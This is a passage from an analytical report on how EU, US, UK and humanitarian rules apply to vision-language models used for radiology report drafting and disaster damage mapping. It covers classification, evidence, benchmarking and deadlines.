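A city might use a VLM to count trees, dropped kerbs and potholes in street photographs to help plan five years of spending. Annex III has no entry for urban planning. The closest is point 2, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission excludes systems that only inform or support, so the survey is not high-risk.

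The answer could change if the city uses the same images to find dangerous defects, but the draft's examples are difficult to reconcile. The draft counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to harm. But it excludes predictive maintenance for roads from this category, calling it one precaution among several. It also classes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it describes the system as an additional component that the operator does not need to manage the bridge.

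The best guide is probably whether something else would catch a failure, since under the draft, people classifying a system should consider backup systems. A VLM that looks for cracks between an engineer's regular inspections has a backup, which is lost if the VLM replaces those inspections. The 2026 definition of a safety component also covers a component whose failure endangers people, which strengthens the case for treating a VLM that replaces inspections as high-risk.

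The Commission would apply point 2 only to operators that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive on resilience. The same crack detector could therefore be high-risk for one road authority and not for another. Suppliers may not know which customers are designated, so a designated operator can require a compliant product in its contract without giving a reason.

### What the provider must do

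Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Four of them have particular consequences for VLMs.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. For the X-ray tool, foreseeable misuse includes asking about conditions the provider never tested. The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. M-25-21 does not require such thresholds.

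Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Where the purpose requires it, the data must also reflect the setting in which the system will be used. A system that maps damage in Italian hill towns, for example, needs more than photographs of wooden houses in Florida. If a company builds on another supplier's foundation model, Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

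Article 14, on human oversight, requires a system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, interpret and reject its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement would have been better. The Act does not specify whether a radiologist should read the X-ray before seeing the system's draft, although the order could affect this bias more than any on-screen warning.

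Under Article 15, a system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must resist attacks such as tampering with training data or feeding the model images designed to mislead it.

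The Act leaves performance thresholds and test procedures largely to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Article 15 itself sets no minimum sensitivity for pneumothorax, no limit on how much accuracy may fall when smoke covers a city, and no number of times to run a VLM on the same image to check its consistency. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

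The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management systems, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard under the Act for accuracy or robustness, and must choose and justify their own tests, such as blurring or darkening images in steps. Even a finished standard may specify how to test but leave the provider to set the pass mark.

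### How the Medical Device Regulation fits in

Device law already applies to the X-ray tool, regardless of when the AI Act's obligations start to apply. The manufacturer writes technical documentation, carries out a clinical evaluation and runs a quality management system. A notified body audits that system and reviews the documentation, on a sampling basis for many devices in the middle classes. If it issues a certificate, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The MDR also requires software to be designed for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use, which is hard to achieve with a VLM that gives different answers to the same image.

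From August 2028, this assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements, so the manufacturer will not need a separate one. Existing device notified bodies may check the AI requirements if the authorities have assessed their competence to do so. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law and similar laws already protect people equally well, so that it can limit duplicate AI duties.

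Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over how far Annex I should separate product law from the AI Act delayed a deal that observers had expected in April 2026. The final text moved machinery from Section A of that annex to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly and the AI requirements come through the product's own law. Medical devices stayed in Section A. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed moving them to Section B as part of a wider revision of the MDR. That move would remove most of the Act's direct duties from the X-ray tool, whose AI safeguards would then depend on what legislators wrote into device law.

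No equivalent product law covers the damage map. Its provider checks compliance itself, without a notified body, and signs the declaration of conformity. An agency that wants independent evidence has to ask for it in the contract or produce its own.

### What the hospital or agency must do

Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties than providers under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. For a rescue agency, this could mean not using night-time images for the map when the provider has validated it only for daylight.

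Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. In general, this applies only to Annex III systems. The deployer describes how, when and how often it will use the system, who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority. A rescue agency might ask whether the map misses more damage in informal settlements, where residents would then wait longer for help. Since the 2026 changes, the deployer can refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

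Critical infrastructure is exempt from this assessment, so a road authority with a high-risk crack detector does not have to complete one. A hospital whose X-ray tool is high-risk only as a medical device does not have to complete one either. The infrastructure exemption is easier to defend for a tool that examines girders than for one that decides which district's water supply is restored first.

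Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to temporarily authorise a high-risk system before the provider has finished the conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. If there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, a civil protection authority can start using the system first and request authorisation without undue delay. If the request is refused, the civil protection authority must immediately stop using the system and discard its outputs.

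Under this derogation, the authority can approve the system only if it concludes that the system meets the technical requirements, so a provider with no test results can give the authority little evidence for approval. For medical devices, only the derogations in device law apply. A rescue agency would do better to have its mapping system assessed before an earthquake than to rely on the derogation.

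### When a user becomes the provider

A hospital or agency can take on the provider's duties without building a model. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. Repurposing is the most likely of these with general-purpose VLMs. If a rescue agency connects a general chat model to its drone images and uses the answers to decide where teams go first, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to manage the system's risks, document it and show that it is accurate enough.

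The company that made the model normally has to share documentation, known failure modes and technical access with an agency that becomes the new provider. But the European Parliament and Council kept an exception for companies that have clearly specified that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An agency should therefore read the terms of use before it starts the project. If they rule out high-risk uses, it could take on all of the provider's duties without this help.

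The MDR has separate rules for devices that a hospital makes and uses only for its own patients. A hospital that meets the conditions, including showing that no equivalent product on the market would meet the need, does not need a notified body, so it is doubtful whether the tool meets the second condition of Article 6(1). It is also unclear whether one doctor who pastes a scan into a chat tool has changed that tool's intended purpose. A hospital that makes the practice routine would find it much harder to argue that the purpose has not changed.

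### The new dates and the dispute over them

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025; wording relaxed in July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as the damage map | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex I products, such as the X-ray tool | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

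The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that standards were missing and that governments had been slow to set up national authorities. They argued that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise describes the aim as giving companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect. This is a reasonable argument for delaying Article 15, since a provider might otherwise pay for robustness tests that a later standard makes obsolete. It is weaker for human oversight or the rights assessment, since an agency does not need a European standard to train coordinators or ask who might be harmed.

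Critics disagree about what is wrong with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought time. People who want stronger protection have the opposite complaint, and the rules for older systems support it. If a provider sells even one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance. These rules reward an early launch and could discourage a provider from replacing an outdated foundation model with a better one.

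The delay matters more for the damage map than for the X-ray tool, because a notified body already examines the X-ray tool under device law. Until December 2027, EU law requires no comparable check before a rescue team uses the map. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), confirms that the new dates are fixed. If the standards on accuracy and robustness are still unfinished by then, providers will have to comply without them unless legislators postpone the duties again.

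## Gathering evidence for medical regulators

In the EU, a notified body reviews the evidence for an X-ray tool. In the US, the FDA normally reviews the evidence itself before a company can sell the tool. The agency has long experience with software that detects findings on scans, but it has not settled how companies should test software that writes reports.

### When image-reading software is a device

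Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). It judges intent partly by labels and advertising, so a disclaimer in the manual will not exempt software that a company advertises for finding fractures.

Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. Under the FDA's updated guidance on such software, it matters whether the software supports a professional's judgement or directs or replaces it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a VLM that reads X-rays cannot qualify, however closely a radiologist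 supervises it.

One product can contain both device and non-device functions. Transcribing a radiologist's dictation and tidying the layout of a finished report are probably not device functions, but writing "small left pleural effusion" after processing the image is. A general chat tool is harder to classify, because its maker may not intend it for diagnosis even if doctors use it that way.

### Routes to the US market

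Most radiology AI is in class II, the FDA's middle risk class, and reaches the market through a 510(k) submission. In it, the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

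The De Novo route is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no suitable predicate. The FDA decides which controls, such as particular tests or warnings, would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If it grants the request, it creates a new device type, and later applicants can use the device as a predicate. It did this in 2018 for ContaCT, Viz.ai's software for flagging suspected strokes on CT scans. The tests the FDA requires for the first report-drafting software to go through De Novo could also apply to competing products. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, generally need premarket approval, a more demanding review.

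A company can request a breakthrough designation from the FDA for a device that may more effectively diagnose or treat a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. The device must also meet one of several other criteria, such as having no approved alternative. The designation gives the company earlier and more frequent advice from the FDA, and priority when it submits its evidence, but the device still needs authorization through a separate route to market.

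The FDA grants the designation based on a reasonable expectation of benefit, often before the main studies are finished. The company still needs a 510(k) clearance, a De Novo grant or a premarket approval before it can sell the device. A hospital that receives a press release about a designation should ask the company for the marketing authorisation's submission number and read the indications for use in the FDA's public database.

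### The usual evidence for radiology AI

A standalone test measures the software's performance without a doctor. The company runs the software on images with a reference standard and reports sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, which show how precise the estimates are. If the software finds 90 of 100 pneumothoraces, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. For triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue, a standalone test may be the main evidence, supported by data on how quickly the software sends alerts.

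Software that influences how a doctor interprets a scan often needs a reader study as well. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several doctors read the same cases with and without the software, usually weeks apart so that they forget the images. If 12 radiologists each read 240 X-rays both ways, the study produces 5,760 readings.

A common measure in these studies is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with the disease as more suspicious than one without it. For $R$ readers, the average benefit of the software is

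$$\Delta = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\text{AUC}_{r,\text{with}} - \text{AUC}_{r,\text{without}}\right)$$

The analysis has to allow for variation among both readers and cases. Otherwise, one unusually weak reader or a few easy X-rays could produce an apparent benefit that other hospitals would not see.

Subgroup results show whether the software performs worse than its average for some groups, such as older patients or images from one manufacturer's scanner. They need more cases than companies tend to expect. If only 20 of the pneumothoraces are in women over 75 and the software finds 18, its sensitivity is again 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to rule out a serious problem in this group.

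The AUC is hard to apply to a report drafter, which produces sentences rather than a suspicion score. A company could instead count clinically significant errors in signed reports, but it would first have to agree with the FDA on which errors qualify.

### The dispute over exemptions

Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some AI software for detection, diagnosis and triage from the 510(k) requirement. The conditional exemption would have let a company with one cleared product add others of the same type without a new submission each time.

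The company based its case on access. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes an "innovation gap" between the US and Europe that, according to the petition, restricts adoption. In November 2024, Keith Dreyer showed an FDA advisory committee a chart that illustrates the gap by comparing the findings AI can report in the US with those available in the UK, the EU and Asia. The chart supports the complaint about slow reviews, but it counts the findings companies offer and does not show that the additional ones are accurate.

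The FDA has four long-standing criteria for exempting a class II device:

- there is no significant history of false claims or of risks from the device;
- the characteristics needed for safe and effective performance are well established;
- users can readily detect changes that affect safety before they cause harm, or the changes would not materially increase the risk;
- changes are unlikely to put the device in a different class.

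The third criterion is the hardest for image-reading AI to meet. Unlike a frayed cable, a rise in missed small pneumothoraces caused by a software update is not visible to a radiologist.

The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, commented on the petition in February. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also replied. A year earlier, the ACR had said that the FDA needed to update its existing pathways for generative AI, while the device lobby group AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

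The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, finding repeated testing deficiencies in submissions for such devices. This finding weakens the argument that a company with one clearance can be trusted to test its next product without FDA review. It does not show that products already on the market are unsafe, since a reviewer who spots a poor test can make the company repeat it, but an exemption would have removed that check.

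### The discussion paper and its risk grid

The FDA's announcement of its August 18, 2026 discussion paper describes an approach inspired "at a high level" by how physicians are trained and evaluated. The paper is not guidance, and no company has to follow it. The FDA states that the paper does not set out what evidence the agency expects in future submissions or address whether it has the legal authority for these ideas.

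Formal policy may take years. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and issued its main guidance later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual products, and it could do the same for tools that draft reports.

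The risk grid has two axes. The horizontal axis shows what a function does and how independently it does it:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as advice to seek emergency care.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes an action autonomously.

The vertical axis rates the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, reports several of the agency's examples. Two of them only provide information, but suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a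 confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The same output may carry more risk if it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist, according to the law firm WSGR. Even a measurement that doesn't direct any action can be risky if the user can't check it. Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice does not make it less directive.

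Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert, compares the grid to the international standard for device risk management, which considers the probability and severity of harm. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) treats less supervision as a higher probability that a wrong output causes harm. The comparison makes the grid easier for device companies to use, because they already keep a risk file in those terms. But the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to classes I to III, as Covington points out.

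### Ten elements of benchmarking

Under the paper's approach, a company would first benchmark the device by running standard tests outside patient care. It would test the finished product because, according to WSGR, prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and workflow can all change how a foundation model performs. For example, MedGemma's published scores would be weak evidence of how well a product performs if it adds its own prompt and a filter that deletes uncertain findings.

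Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would choose among them according to the intended use and risk. The right-hand column below gives examples of possible tests for a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The FDA has not proposed these tests.

| Element | Possible test for a chest X-ray drafter |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising and escalating emergencies | Does the draft highlight a large pneumothorax, without raising alarms about normal X-rays? |
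| S.2 Staying within scope | Does the tool decline to report a hand X-ray, but accept an unusual chest X-ray? |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Does the draft express doubt when the image is unclear? |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Do the findings match the reference standard and current guidelines? |
| E.2 Gathering and analysing information | Does the tool keep looking after the first abnormality? |
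| E.3 Quantitative analysis | Are measurements correct, with the right units? |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Can the radiologist find and correct a mistake quickly? |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Do the findings stay the same across repeated runs and reworded prompts? |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Does sensitivity hold across age, sex and body size? |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | If the tool can order a CT scan, does it wait for approval? |

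The letters stand for safety (S), clinical proficiency (E), generalizability (R) and agentic conduct (A). Group A applies only to devices that plan and carry out several steps or use other software. A device can fail S.2 by refusing too often or by answering questions outside its scope.

Element R.1 covers repeated runs, paraphrased inputs, changes in the order of inputs, and long conversations. For a drafter with a fixed prompt, repeated runs are probably the most informative of these. Long conversations matter only if the radiologist can ask follow-up questions. The order of inputs matters if the tool receives several images, such as a current X-ray and an earlier one. Changing their order should not make the tool report a growing effusion as shrinking.

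Two drafters with the same average sensitivity can behave very differently in repeated runs. Suppose that both find 90% of pneumothoraces. Drafter A finds the same 90 of 100 every time and always misses the other ten. Drafter B has a 90% chance of finding each one on any run. If the hospital runs the tool three times and accepts an alarm from any run, A still finds 90%. B finds

$$1 - (1 - 0.9)^3 = 0.999$$

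or 99.9%, if its errors are independent. There is a cost, because a false-alarm rate of 5% per run rises to about 14% over three runs. One run per image would hide this difference. For drafter A, the company should look for what the ten missed cases have in common, such as being very small or partly hidden by a rib.

Innolitics' list for R.1 includes changes to wording and order, but not poor image quality. A company that tests an X-ray tool only on that list could miss the tool's most likely problems, such as those with images from portable machines or of patients who cannot sit up straight.

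The company would fix its methods and acceptance criteria before testing. The people who judge the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the foundation model. The FDA would expect the same independence if the judge is a language model. Innolitics, which has asked the agency since 2024 to accept such judges, suggests having people label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a model label the rest. That would save money, but the model could repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so experts still need to check a sample of its judgements.

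Lenz's criticism is more basic. She argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and that the FDA has not discussed how a company should derive acceptance criteria for outputs that vary. This omission is serious because a company can run every test in the table without knowing whether a sensitivity of 90% is enough.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

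Benchmarks may not reveal how a tool performs with real users and patients. The FDA is therefore considering five further methods, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure:

- **Retrospective evaluation:** the company runs the device on inputs from past patients, and may add synthetic data where real data is scarce.
- **Shadow deployment:** the device processes live cases, but clinicians do not see its output.
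- **Standardised patient interactions:** trained actors play patients.
- **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from.
- **Prospective study:** the company follows patients while clinicians use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. Actors playing patients are useful for testing a chatbot that takes a medical history, but they add little when testing a model that drafts reports from X-rays alone.

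Shadow deployment uses the hospital's normal mix of patients, but it can be slow. If 1 in 100 X-rays shows a pneumothorax, the hospital needs about 10,000 X-rays to collect 100 cases. Retrospective sets can include more positive cases from the start. Neither method shows how the draft changes a radiologist's decisions, because the radiologist never sees it.

When text has no single correct version, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice can decide the result. If the median radiologist finds 85% of the pneumothoraces that a panel identifies, a drafter that finds 88% beats the median radiologist but misses 12% of those the panel identifies. The FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would get without them, such as a delayed reading by a specialist. That comparison could justify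 a weaker tool for a rural clinic at night than for a hospital with a radiologist on duty.

Depending on the intended use, the FDA might evaluate the clinician and the device together. For a drafter, the share of true findings missing from signed reports is

$$m = d\,a + (1-d)\,b$$

where $d$ is the share of findings the draft omits, $a$ is the share of those omissions the radiologist also misses, and $b$ is the share of correctly drafted findings the radiologist wrongly deletes. Suppose that radiologists working alone miss 8%, the draft omits 10%, and $b$ is 1%. If radiologists miss half of the draft's omissions, 5.9% of findings are missing from signed reports, which is an improvement. If they miss nine in ten, the figure is 9.9%, and the tool makes reporting worse. The drafter's own sensitivity is 90% in both cases, so a standalone test cannot distinguish them.

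### Testing a chest X-ray drafter

A company that wants to sell a drafter in the US could apply the paper's ideas as follows, although its legal duties come from existing device law.

1. **Write a narrow intended use.** For example, the tool drafts findings from frontal chest X-rays of adults for a radiologist who reads each image and signs the report. The company fixes the prompt and blocks X-rays of children, which it has not tested.

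2. **Choose a route.** The tool analyses images for diagnosis, so it is a device. A cleared triage tool is a doubtful predicate because it only flags scans, while the drafter describes everything it finds. De Novo is therefore more likely, and the company can ask the FDA for written feedback before it submits anything.

3. **Place each function on the grid.** "Small left pleural effusion" is information, while "urgent chest drain recommended" directs an action. A missed pneumothorax could cause severe harm in either case. The company could remove recommendations from the first version, which would lower its position on one axis but not the other.

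4. **Set the pass marks.** The company might require the lower end of the confidence interval for pneumothorax sensitivity to be above 85%, and set a limit on how often the finding changes between five runs. It should record the clinical reason for each figure.

5. **Benchmark the finished product.** The test version should have the same image resizing, prompt, filters and model version as the product on sale. A sensitivity of 90 out of 100 would fail the example pass mark, since the interval starts at about 83%. The company would have to improve the tool, or decide in advance to test more cases.

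6. **Confirm the results with clinicians.** The company could start with past X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data and then run the tool in shadow mode. If the results are good enough, a reader study or prospective study could compare signed reports with and without drafts.

7. **Report the failures with the averages.** The submission should list missed urgent findings individually and give subgroup results with their intervals. If the tool missed none of 60 large pneumothoraces, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

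The paper suggests that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. A company cannot assume it will, and Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice.

### What commenters told the FDA

The FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice by the October deadline or soon after, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but wants the FDA to use them to decide what evidence a device needs, not its class or route to market. Its members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, who would bear the cost of a stricter system.

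The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design products around them instead of around the risk. For example, deleting one sentence about a chest drain could move the X-ray drafter to another category without changing the risk of a missed pneumothorax.

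The Chamber also objects to testing for "competency" and would prefer tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. This is a good objection for image-reading tools, because a VLM that reports effusions well may still miss rib fractures, whereas a doctor who passes an exam has usually shown abilities that extend beyond the questions. The FDA's elements allow each task to be tested separately, so the disagreement may be more about the word "competency" than about the tests themselves.

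Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for defects in the model, which a hospital cannot inspect, but less so for errors made when a radiologist accepts a draft without checking it, because those depend on both the product and the hospital. The American Medical Association, in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

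### Products with and without authorisation

MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but that most did not include generative AI. Companies sometimes advertise a clearance for a product "built on a foundation model", which can suggest that the FDA has approved a model that writes reports, even when the agency reviewed a different output.

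In 2025, the FDA cleared Aidoc's software for flagging rib fractures on CT scans. The software uses the company's CARE foundation model, but its output is a flag, so the company could test it in much the same way as an older classifier.

Harrison.ai has clearances for triage tools, including one for pneumothorax on chest X-rays, but these do not cover Harrison.Rad, its report-writing model. Like those tools, DeepHealth's cleared Saige-Dx has fixed outputs. It marks suspicious areas on mammograms and assigns levels of suspicion. Cognita's chest X-ray model drafts report text and has received a breakthrough designation, which does not permit the company to sell the model.

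In December 2025, the FDA cleared a tool from the company UpDoc that includes a language model, through a 510(k). Innolitics describes the tool as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, so it is a weak precedent for a model that drafts reports, where the generated text is itself the clinical output.

In August 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies petitioned the FDA over VLMs that companies sell without authorisation. Mosaic belongs to Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice that also owns Cognita, so it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors that skip FDA review. The legal argument for enforcement is still strong when a company markets a VLM for interpreting scans, because the exclusion for decision support does not cover image analysis.

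A radiologist's check and signature could reduce the risk on the FDA's grid, but the software still does the same thing with the image, even if the seller says it only prepares text. A seller has a better defence if it offers a general model and makes no medical claims, or supplies the software only for research. A hospital that plans to use the drafts in patient care should not rely on either defence.

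### The UK and international regulators

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Manufacturers need a clinical evaluation and technical documentation, and an independent approved body must assess devices above the lowest risk class. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies explore difficult regulatory questions with the agency. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. The pilot included a Philips project to generate the summary section of radiology reports.

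The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the FDA and the MHRA, publishes guidance that is not binding unless a regulator adopts it. For clinical evaluation of software, the forum asks for three kinds of evidence: a valid link between the output and the clinical condition, correct processing of the input, and a clinically meaningful result in the intended population. In its 2025 principles for machine learning, it adds that test data should be independent of training data and that developers should assess how the human and the AI perform together. A company that has measured errors in signed reports for the FDA could therefore use much of the same evidence in the UK, if the patients and reporting practices are similar enough.

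## Meeting the requirements of emergency and humanitarian bodies

No emergency-management or humanitarian body appears to require a damage-mapping tool to pass a test before people use it after a disaster. These bodies offer principles, data rules and voluntary procedures, and leave the agency that uses the tool to set the pass mark. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell software that reads X-rays, but it can sell a damage-mapping tool to a county emergency office without first passing any test of the maps' accuracy.

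### From the first picture to aid decisions

In the first hours, an emergency manager wants to know which districts have the worst damage and which roads are open. Totals matter more than individual houses then, and a total can be right even when many labels are wrong. Suppose a storm destroys 200 of a town's 1,000 houses. A model finds 80% of them and wrongly labels 5% of the other 800 as destroyed. It reports 160 + 40 = 200 destroyed houses, which is the correct total, although it missed 40 destroyed houses and wrongly flagged 40 others.

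The same map is much less useful for setting search priorities, because a team goes to a particular building. Before using it this way, an agency needs to know the model's sensitivity to collapsed buildings for the local type of housing and the hazard that struck. It also needs to know whether the collapsed buildings the model misses share a feature, such as an intact roof above a collapsed ground floor.

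When a model's damage map helps decide who gets aid, one wrong label can deprive a household of money it needs, even if the total for the district is accurate. The evidence should then include a comparison with inspections on the ground and error rates for different neighbourhoods, and there should be a way to contest a label. There is usually time to inspect a sample of the houses first, because many aid decisions take days or weeks, whereas a search starts within hours.

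Someone may pass a map made for the first purpose to people who want to use it for the other two. A simple precaution is to print the permitted use on the map, for example "district totals only, not for decisions about individual houses".

### What governments and international bodies require

In the US, memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact uses of AI but does not bind the states and counties that run much of the disaster response. FEMA's public description of its damage assessments gives a time target but no accuracy target. In the EU, a map used to set rescue priorities will come under the AI Act's high-risk rules in December 2027, but the provider will check its own compliance.

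State and local buyers in the US depend heavily on what vendors tell them. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency management. Companies claimed to follow either of two well-known AI governance standards for less than 1% of these products. Nobody can independently verify a claim to follow the first, NIST's voluntary risk framework. The second, ISO/IEC 42001, allows independent certification, but only of how an organisation manages AI, so a certified company could still sell a map that misses many collapsed buildings.

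About three-quarters of the products were in use at several sites or across many countries, but Jensen and colleagues warn that deployment is not evidence of performance. Similarly, Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the US Council of the International Association of Emergency Managers, told Newsweek that sales demonstrations often use controlled scenarios and clean data (Daftari, *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*, 2026).

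RAND researchers propose an independent clearinghouse that would evaluate products and publish buyers' guides, as Consumer Reports does for household goods. It would be the closest thing this field has to a premarket test, although companies could still sell products that did badly.

The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* cover operational data managed by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, and data that other organisations manage within activities OCHA coordinates, such as needs assessments. The guidelines matter to an agency that wants to upload drone images of a refugee camp to a commercial model. However, they concern how the agency handles the images, so it could follow them and still produce a bad map.

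The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) supports the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement between countries to reduce disaster losses by 2030, which sets targets for countries rather than software. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme have worked more directly on AI, setting up a focus group on AI for natural disaster management in 2020 and later a global initiative on AI and natural hazards. ITU focus groups write reports that can inform voluntary standards, but this work does not appear to have produced a minimum score that damage maps must meet.

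The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has an AI policy based on principles such as doing no harm. The policy guides the ICRC's own work but does not bind the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, which are separate organisations and carry out much of the movement's disaster relief.

A principle such as "the system should be reliable" cannot be tested until someone adds a measure, a dataset and a consequence for failing. A rescue agency could write: "The map must find at least 240 of 300 buildings that ground inspectors judged to have collapsed, in earthquakes that the developer did not use for training. Otherwise we will not use it to direct searches." The threshold of 240 is only an example, and an agency might reasonably choose a different one, but two people who read the result would agree on whether the map had passed.

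Jensen and colleagues found that 78% of products need a continuous internet connection and only 10% work fully offline. Before buying a product, a county can inexpensively check whether it works offline by disconnecting the network during the demonstration.

### The SAFE AI project

Humanitarian workers have taken up AI faster than their employers have written rules for it. According to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026), 75% of practitioners regularly use AI tools for work, but fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal AI policy. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that the policies of individual agencies cannot close this gap alone.

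SAFE AI is the most detailed assurance scheme for humanitarian AI among those described here. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory, using UK government funding. It is free and voluntary, and following it does not lead to a certificate.

McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE AI*, sort uses of AI into three tiers:

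- Tier 1 is for advisory, easily reversible and mainly internal uses that do not directly influence decisions about people.
- Tier 2 is for uses that influence priorities, targeting or operations while people keep oversight.
- Tier 3 is for uses that directly affect people's access to assistance, protection or information.

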